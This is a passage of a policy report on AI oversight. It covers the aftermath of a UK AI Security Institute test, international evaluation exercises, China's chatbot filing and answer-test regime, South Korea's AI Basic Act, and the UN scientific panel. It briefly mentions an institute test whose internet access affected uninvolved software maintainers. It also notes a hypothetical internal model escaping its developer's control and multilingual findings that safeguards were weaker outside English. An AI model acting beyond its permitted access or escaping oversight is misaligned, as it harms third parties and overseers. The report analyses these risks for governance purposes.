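The software maintainers had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and nobody represented them when the institute decided to allow internet access. The institute says it once considered the risk acceptable but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. No outside body had to approve the test, and the institute investigated its own conduct afterward.

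The institute did this more openly than the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash. It published the number of runs, described its own errors, and notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties. The institute deserves credit for this openness, but it was voluntary. A future director or minister could decide that a similar incident was too embarrassing or too sensitive for national security to publish.

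The institute also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, but the two had not agreed on its scope when the institute published its report. METR has the right expertise, but the institute says its own settings were common practice among evaluators, so METR may have some of the same blind spots. A specialist in computer security or in the ethics of experiments on people might ask different questions.

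MPs provide some external oversight. In October the business committee questioned the institute and senior officials, after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and from four AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). A hearing like this can show whether the institute has a convincing explanation, but MPs are unlikely to find an error in thousands of pages of test records.

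In aviation, a body that neither builds nor certifies aircraft investigates accidents. Britain could similarly apply its planned reporting of AI incidents and near misses to both companies and government testers, and send the reports to someone outside the institute. The government has not settled the details of its reporting plan.

### The international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. In November 2024 some of them formed an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

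The network's members compare methods but have no power to inspect a company or bind one another. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same tests to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Small differences in how each institute ran a test changed the scores. In a second exercise, members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In a third, they examined AI agents, including whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud.

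Testers learn more from these results about their tests than about whether a particular model is safe. The results still matter for enforcement, because a company that loses access to a market over a test will ask another laboratory to repeat it, and the regulator's case will look weak if the second laboratory gets a different score. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. They would need permission to run the same exercises on the most capable unreleased models.

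### Voluntary access and candour

Supporters of voluntary testing think companies are more open with a tester that can't punish them. Some evidence supports this view. Developers have given the institute unreleased models and let it turn off their safeguards. In aviation, Boeing played down its MCAS flight-control software to its regulator, the FAA, while pilots readily report their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them.

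It is too early to compare what companies tell a regulator with what they tell a voluntary partner, because the European Commission made its first formal requests to AI developers only in August 2026. Companies also do not always choose to be open. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

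Voluntary access also depends on good relations with AI companies, which can become too close. In September the chair of the Commons science committee objected that Matt Clifford was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds AI research. Clifford had previously advised a prime minister on AI.

The main weakness of voluntary access became obvious that month, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) adds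 that the request reportedly covered the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

The Trump administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days. The interruption was short, but a tester that misses the weeks before a release cannot find problems before the public gets the model. The companies may have been willing to cooperate, but they had made no binding promise to Britain, and the American government had shown in June that it could take a model off the market within hours.

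A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. It would work best when the company's own reluctance was the only obstacle. If the US government objected, the company would have to choose between the two governments, and might delay or skip its British launch. Even then, British ministers would know that nobody had tested the model for them, and could warn hospitals and utilities not to rely on it.

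Companies could still be candid with the institute under such a law. Parliament could require them to provide access and report serious incidents, give a separate regulator the power to punish them, and protect them from fines for problems they disclose early and fix. Companies would probably be somewhat more guarded, because the institute would have to pass its most serious findings to the regulator. That seems acceptable in exchange for access that neither a company nor the White House could end with a single request.

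## China's filing and security assessment system

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it against a national standard, give the results to a regulator, and wait for a filing number. American and British developers, by contrast, can refuse to let their governments test a model. The Chinese test mostly covers what the chatbot says, especially about politics, with very little on whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

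The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* calls them China's first regulation specifically for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there.

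### A regulator that belongs to both Party and state

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing and security assessment system. The CAC is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so the same officials carry out the Party's policy on online speech, write regulations for AI companies, and decide which chatbots may open to the public.

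This gives the CAC more influence over other ministries than an ordinary regulator would have. It also makes the CAC harder to challenge. Chinese law lets a company sue a state agency over its decisions, but the courts do not review Party decisions, and the Party also leads the courts.

Several other bodies share the work. The industry ministry regulates telecoms and the devices that connect to them, and the public security ministry investigates crimes such as voice-cloning fraud. Provincial cyberspace offices receive companies' applications and do much of the checking. A national standards committee, TC260, writes standards that turn general duties into specific tests. Most are formally voluntary, but officials use them to judge applications, so a company that ignored them would be unlikely to get a filing number.

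### How a chatbot gets its filing number

Oversight applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). Officials read this broadly enough to include public chatbots. This criterion doesn't depend on computation, so Lanting, an imaginary Hangzhou company that wants to offer its language model as a public chatbot, would face the same process whether its model is at the frontier or years behind it.

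1. **Algorithm filing.** Lanting describes its algorithm and what it is for in the CAC's online system. This duty comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which give officials 30 working days to process a complete file.
2. **Security self-assessment.** Lanting, or a firm it hires, checks the training data, the model and the safeguards. Staff read at least 4,000 random items of training data, and at least 96% have to be acceptable.
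3. **Answer tests.** Lanting puts three sets of questions to the chatbot and records how it responds.
4. **Provincial review.** The cyberspace office of Zhejiang province receives the assessment, the test questions, the list of keywords that Lanting blocks, and its instructions to the people who label data. Officials also try the chatbot themselves.
5. **Central filing.** The province passes the case to the CAC, which can ask for changes. If it is satisfied, it issues a number and publishes the names of the service and the company.

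The figures for the third step come from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and takes the same approach.

| Questions | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
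| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The chatbot has to answer the third set of questions, which includes some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Lanting therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive, and officials can judge whether the answers are acceptable.

The general test covers 31 risks. Eight concern what the document calls core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the state, violence, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy. The last two concern accuracy and reliability in uses such as medicine.

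A chatbot can meet the overall pass mark of 90% and still fail completely on one of these risks. Suppose 50 of Lanting's 2,000 questions are about ethnic hatred and its chatbot gets all of them wrong. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those questions. If the other 975 answers were fine, Lanting would score 97.5% and pass. Lanting also writes the questions itself, so it can choose ones it knows its chatbot handles well. The officials' own tests are a useful check on this, but the public can't see how thorough they are because the CAC publishes the list of approved services without the test results.

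Lanting can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public without a filing, so in practice the filing works more like a licence than a notice. If Lanting had built the chatbot on a model that another company had already filed, it could have used a lighter procedure and registered with its local office.

### More than a thousand services

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 of the lighter registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, prominently or on its product page.

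The list is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings at the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Companies completed another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, and the pace rose from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October. Officials may have become more efficient or hired more people, but they may also be spending less time on each case. The published figures don't include the number of rejected applications, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

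Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Shanghai keeps a separate list, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). A few local offices therefore see a large share of the industry, which should help them build expertise. But they work for cities and provinces that want their AI companies to grow, and Beijing's government advertises its number of filings as an economic achievement.

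Foreign companies have to file as well. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to iPads and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked without the cooperation of a government abroad.

China's register is probably much more complete than the Dutch one, because a Chinese company that skips filing risks losing access to its customers, while a Dutch agency could go on using an algorithm it left out.

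### Labels that people and software can read

Since 1 September 2025, services have also had to label what their models produce. People can see or hear some of these labels, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. Others are hidden in the file's metadata and state that AI made the content, name the company whose service produced it, and give a reference number.

Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they must tell viewers that AI made the content. If the label is missing but the user says they used AI, or the platform's software detects signs of it, the platform must warn viewers that the content may be AI-generated. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling before accepting it.

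The labeling system divides the work among several companies, so it can still function if one of them fails. It won't stop a determined forger, who can remove metadata by taking a screenshot or use a downloaded model that adds no labels. Users can also ask a service for a file without a visible label, as long as the service keeps a record of the request for at least six months.

Those records make China's labelling rule more powerful than a similar rule would be elsewhere. Chinese internet users generally have to register under their real identity, so investigators can use a reference number to trace a fake video to the person who ordered it. This helps fraud victims, but it also helps officials find people who make satirical videos about politicians.

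### What officials do when companies break the rules

The CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns, in which offices across the country pursue one kind of violation for a few months. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By June officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of content, and punished about 3,700 accounts. Their targets included apps that digitally undressed people in photographs or copied voices without consent.

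Labelling became a priority the following year. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, lists a February crackdown on accounts spreading falsehoods without an AI label. The same month, the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC also sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI over labelling. Both belong to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, so the campaign extended to a major developer. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes stricter enforcement, driven by labelling and new rules for particular sectors.

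These figures show that officials are active, but they are much weaker evidence that people are safer. The regulator compiles the figures itself and could count an app twice if its owner reopens it under another name. A draft revision of the general rules for internet services, published in July 2026, includes measures against such owners. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that it would blacklist serious offenders and could ban them from the business.

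China's fines are small by European standards. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. But officials can also summon a company's managers, order changes, and suspend a service. For a company whose whole business is a chatbot in China, a suspension of several weeks could be much worse than the fine.

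### Dangerous abilities and work inside the laboratory

The filing process is well suited to finding problems that appear in a chatbot's ordinary answers. A reviewer can ask the chatbot about Tiananmen Square, a stranger's home address, or a medical problem, and judge the replies. The process also identifies a company that officials can hold responsible.

Officials learn much less about dangerous abilities from the general test of answers, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The test also includes nothing comparable to the British institute's cyber ranges.

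Lanting could also use a powerful model internally for months before applying for a filing, because the Interim Measures exempt AI that the public can't use. If the model escaped Lanting's control during those months, officials would not yet have reviewed it. The filing duty also may not cover the release of a model's weights, because it applies to services, and a file that anyone can download and run is not clearly a service. The CAC has no filing to suspend once people outside China have downloaded the weights.

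Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to these risks. In September 2025, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the new version kept the Party's focus on content but also covered nuclear, chemical and biological misuse, and included more on open models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, including ways to roll back to an earlier version during development. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

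Guidance doesn't oblige companies to run tests, and binding law has changed less than the guidance has. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI that provides for better ethical rules, more monitoring of risks, and support for research and computing. The clause doesn't specify what a frontier developer must do before releasing a model.

Research institutions have also been slow to agree on how urgent the problem is. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which an earlier Carnegie Endowment study describes. Later that year, however, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to the research organisation Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.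 The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, a more immediate problem that the filing process had not solved.

In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks. It also reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model and measures by the developer of the Kimi models to limit their use in cyberattacks. These are encouraging signs that companies are considering dangers outside the filing test. But they provide much less assurance than a rule requiring every frontier developer to do the same, since a company can drop a voluntary precaution when a competitor gets ahead.

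Concordia AI's tests are a reason not to read too much into the new documents, because models can easily become more dangerous even as official attention increases. Early in 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By its summer update, its risk indices had risen severalfold.

In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) went further than the Chinese rules by recommending that models be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set limits in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so the idea has some support inside the industry, but the report does not represent any government. It also found that fewer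 than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### New rules for agents and companions

China has moved faster on products that people already use. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in AI agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the notice calls for risk assessments and improves the testing devices undergo before they can join the telecoms network. A company must prepare a plan and get an expert evaluation before upgrading an agent on devices already in use.

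Reviewing upgrades is sensible because a software change can make a product dangerous, as Boeing's expansion of MCAS did, and an agent's maker can update millions of phones overnight. Reviewers will find it hard to decide which updates matter enough to examine, since phone software changes constantly.

The standards committee's work on agents is broader. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report by a major standards body that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. The newsletter also covers new rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer emotional relationships. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors and need a parent's consent for users under 14. The final rules softened several requirements but strengthened protections for children. This suggests that companies can influence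 Chinese rules before they take effect, even if they have little chance of overturning them afterwards.

### Does control over speech make the oversight better?

Supporters of the Chinese system can point to how much information it gives the government. Under the Interim Measures, officials can require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and they receive some of this information before the service launches. The European Commission has only recently begun to make formal requests for information, and American states rely mostly on what companies disclose about themselves.

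The government also acts quickly. It issued the Interim Measures less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU took about three years to turn its first proposal into the AI Act. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who praises China's approach of starting with small, flexible laws on particular problems. This approach eases Collingridge's dilemma somewhat, because officials can correct a narrow rule without rewriting a whole code.

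Critics argue that the government built this system largely to control speech. The first group of risks in the test includes harm to the country's image, and a cautious company will block more than the rules require. The cap on refusals limits this overblocking only for the kinds of questions in the test. A chatbot that gives everyone the official version of a historical event would pass, although a reader might consider that a worse failure than refusing to answer.

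I think the critics are right about the system's purpose, but parts of it could still be useful for safety. A requirement to submit a model for testing could work just as well if the test were about pathogens. The lack of independent review is harder to separate from the rest of the system. Outside experts can't obtain the results of a provincial test, newspapers can't freely investigate why the CAC approved a service, and no opposition party can question its director. Outside pressure of all these kinds helped expose the Dutch childcare scandal. If a provincial office in China approved a dangerous model to help a local company, the public might never learn of it.

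### A general AI law, but no date

China still has no national law specifically on AI. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on a comprehensive law in its plan for the year. The legislature was more cautious in its own plan, asking the responsible bodies to research and draft a law that it would consider when circumstances allowed.

On 3 November an official of the national planning commission again promised to speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The official also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which could cover the period before release that the filing process misses. Several groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts of the legislation, but the government has not committed to any of them.

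A new law could add tests for dangerous abilities to the filing process without creating another regulator. It would need a threshold for which services to test, because checking all 1,245 filed services for knowledge of biological weapons would waste scarce experts' time on products that share a few underlying models. It would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, which the regulator would need to test without waiting for a company to apply to launch a chatbot.

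## South Korea and other countries without frontier developers

Nearly all leading AI developers are based in China or the United States, which gives those two governments power over them. Most other governments have to deal with models made by foreign companies that they cannot license or tax. They can ban a service at home, but then their own businesses and hospitals lose a useful tool, and a criminal in another country can still use the model against them.

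*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) calls the jurisdictions it covers "AI middle powers". They have large markets or regional influence, but none of their developers has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Among them, South Korea has gone furthest in writing its own binding rules for the companies that build such models.

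### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it and also promotes the AI industry. The US International Trade Administration describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". A National AI Strategy Committee sets legislative policy for the whole government. According to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026), the committee decided on 6 November to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones. A separate law will cover defence and national security, which the act does not.

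The act requires companies to tell people when a product uses generative AI and to label what the AI produces. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in certain fields, such as loan assessment, that could seriously affect people. The act also sets duties for the most powerful models.

A company with a high-impact system must be able to explain the system's decisions, protect users, keep a person in charge and document its safety measures. It must also publish the main details on its website and keep records for five years, as Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) sets out. But it only has to "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, so a company that didn't do the assessment could argue that it had met this requirement by trying.

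It's not always clear which companies these rules cover. The act applies to companies that "provide" AI. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides only loans. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, and would have less reason to challenge the result. Kang also wants clearer rules for cases where an employee decides after seeing an AI score. The Dutch childcare model would have raised this problem, because officials made the final decision in every case it selected.

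South Korea's frontier rules apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, are state of the art, and could have a severe impact. Their developers must assess and manage the risks and send the ministry the results of their safety measures. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and any model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally face the EU's extra duties but not Korea's.

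Korea's threshold is the same one Schwab and colleagues use to decide whether a country has a frontier developer. They estimate that no Korean company had crossed it by the end of July 2026, so for now the frontier rules apply only to foreign companies.

### Reaching companies abroad

The act covers conduct in other countries if it affects the Korean market or Korean users. To give the ministry someone to deal with, a foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

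- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million);
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won;
- it had an average of at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year;
- the ministry has already fined it for ignoring an order.

According to 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the domestic representative submits the results of a frontier developer's safety measures, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and helps the company comply with the high-impact rules, including by checking that documents are accurate and up to date. The company is liable if the representative breaks the law while doing this work.

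By early August, only Anthropic had registered a representative, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026). The ministry was in contact with other foreign companies and planned to meet them by the end of the year to press them to register. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* names OpenAI and Google among the companies large enough to meet the thresholds. Some large companies may not need a representative because they have a Korean office. Even so, one registration after six months is a poor result for a rule meant to connect the ministry with foreign developers.

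### Small fines and a year without them

A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, about $14,000, whether it is a first or a third violation. Calder, the imaginary American developer with a turnover of €8 billion, takes in that much in about a minute. The act's highest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, while the EU could fine Calder more than ten thousand times as much.

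When a company breaks the high-impact rules, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem and can fine it only if it disobeys, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists a more serious corrective order, suspending a service that threatens safety. A suspension could cost a company with a million Korean users far more than $21,000, but it would also affect those users, so the ministry is unlikely to use it for a missing document.

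The small fines are mostly on hold for now. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so regular fines could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. It has also put off fact-finding investigations, except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, published before the law took effect, quotes official documents promising an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

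It is reasonable to delay fines when companies don't yet know what a new law requires, but harder to defend delaying investigations. The ministry could investigate without punishing anyone, and would then know which companies were ready when the grace period ended.

So far the ministry has mostly given advice. By late September its support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Some of the confusion concerns hidden labels, which a company can use only if it also tells users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. A bill in the National Assembly would divide the labelling duties between companies that develop models and companies that use them.

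Korea still lacks a general channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Under the financial supervisor's guidelines, banks and other financial companies should report an incident that could spread through the financial system, even if it has not happened yet. That would cover near misses, which the EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't clearly include. But the guidelines are voluntary, set no deadline and apply to only one industry. In August the government was consulting on a notice for frontier developers that might fill part of the gap.

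### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues studied what governments' documents on general-purpose AI require, since a country can publish many without obliging anyone to act. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how strong the wording was, and whether it was legally binding. They also recorded when a search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each place.

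The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 of the provisions (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and Korea 8, while about half the jurisdictions had none. Even the binding rules often apply to someone other than the developer. Britain's 12 all come from laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

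About four in five of the 144 bodies named in the documents existed before they began working on AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers.

Reporting is the weakest of the four areas. Just 27 provisions deal with it, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU rules, and the third applies to Brazilian courts. Except under EU law, no developer in the 19 countries studied has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

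The paper's summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but a later chapter counts Article 30 of Korea's act as such a duty. It is safer to conclude that at most one of the countries studied outside the EU has one.

The study is a working paper, and its 22% figure has several limitations. The researchers normally counted each section of a document once, so a long set of guidelines could outweigh a short, strict law. They chose the countries deliberately, partly for the languages they could read, so the results may not apply elsewhere. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act and included the EU in the sample, which makes the EU look more complete and raises the total of binding rules. They used AI-assisted translation, with checks, for the Korean texts.

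The study also covers only the text of the documents. A central bank's guidance may not be law, but a bank that ignores it could lose its licence. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A government that cannot license an American developer can still license the banks that buy its models, and put pressure on the developer through those banks. But existing regulators mostly hear about problems their rules already cover. If an AI model fails without causing a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, there may be no requirement to report it.

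### Japan's lighter approach

Japan passed an AI act in May 2025. The act created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy, but it imposes no fines. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions, none of which is in binding law.

The government still has influence as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to fill in check sheets, and requires checks before release and after a major update to the model. These requirements apply only to companies that sell to the state.

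A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If so, Japan's guidance may get as much cooperation from domestic companies as Korea's law does. But this is one person's account, and a developer in San Francisco is less likely to treat a Japanese ministry's guidance as an order. Korea's law at least gives its ministry a legal basis for insisting on cooperation, though this helps only if the ministry is willing to use it when the grace period ends.

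### How far EU rules reach

Countries without strong rules of their own may still benefit from the EU's. When a large market sets strict requirements, companies sometimes follow them everywhere because running two systems would cost more. People call this the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the EU's data protection law, which led companies to rebuild how they stored and handled data. They often had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

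AI may work differently. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but write the EU's risk assessments and other documents only for European customers. A counterargument is that many safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. This seems right for some measures but not others. Koreans benefit along with Europeans when a developer protects its model's weights from theft or removes a dangerous ability, but they gain little from a safety report that only the AI Office can read.

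Switzerland seems to be relying on this effect. The researchers found only one Swiss document in scope, and an expert attributed the gap to the reach of EU law. Korean companies that sell in Europe also have to follow the EU's rules, although *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that people in the industry expect little additional effect inside Korea.

### Should these countries leave frontier developers alone?

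In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He thinks the Brussels effect worked for data protection because few politicians were paying attention. Governments now see AI as a strategic technology, and the US administration watches for foreign rules that constrain American companies. If an EU requirement became a real burden, a developer could ask Washington for help, and Europe would risk retaliation.

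Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it uses up influence a country needs for its own interests and makes safety look like a foreign cause to Americans. He would rather middle powers prepare for AI's effects at home. They could strengthen their defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and plan for a future in which work and tax revenue move to American AI companies.

Events since January give his view some support. In June, the US export order cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models within hours. In September, Britain's institute lost early access to new models for 17 days because the White House had asked developers to wait. Both cases show how little control other countries have. The EU's powers over frontier developers are too new to settle the question. The Commission has asked for information but has not yet imposed anything burdensome.

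Most middle powers already do roughly what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of these countries' rules concern how people and organisations use AI, and that 90 prohibitions target a use while only 24 target an ability. The main disagreement is therefore whether these countries should also build bodies that test models and collect incident reports.

The case for building them is strong, even on Leicht's own terms. A government cannot prepare its hospitals for AI-assisted cyberattacks without knowing what current models can do. It does not need Washington's permission to test models already on sale, though it would learn about a danger later than a tester with early access. It can also require local companies to report failures without having any control over the developer.

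Such bodies would be more useful if they worked together. If a fault in a widely used model caused one serious accident a year in each of twenty countries, each government would see a single odd case, but a shared database would show twenty similar ones. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining such reports. They suggest sharing national incident records with the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers from a developer and restrict its model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they cooperate.

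Cooperation also has limits. The partner with the most money and expertise tends to choose the methods and priorities, and a country that depends on American technology may not want to join a public complaint about an American company. Countries can agree more easily to share incident records than to impose a joint ban, because they can share records without threatening anyone.

Leicht has since made a much more ambitious proposal. In an interview with Tom Reed published by 80,000 Hours, he said that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He considers a shared supply chain with the United States the best outcome. Building their own models would give these countries developers they could regulate directly. But it would cost about $125 billion a year, roughly 1,500 times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, so they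 could afford to set up testing and reporting bodies long before deciding whether to build a model.

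## The United Nations panel and the Council of Europe convention

A country that can't regulate a frontier developer on its own can try to act through an international body. The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI, and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty. The G7 group of rich democracies has a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. None of these bodies can search a laboratory, demand a document from a developer or stop a release.

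### Forty experts and a disputed vote

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main job is to summarise existing research once a year without telling governments what to do. They may not cover military AI, including autonomous weapons.

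UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people who had answered an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them to the panel. Under the resolution, Guterres had to consider expertise, geography and gender, and at most two members could share a nationality or affiliation. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had reviewed. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

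The United States had let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. The UN reported 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions, so 72 countries did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's links with Russian state institutions. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, which put the United States at odds with many of its allies.

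### Distance from governments and from companies

The obvious model for the panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later, but it also lets each government try to weaken them, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

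Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and more say in who sat on it. Richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence the panel. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

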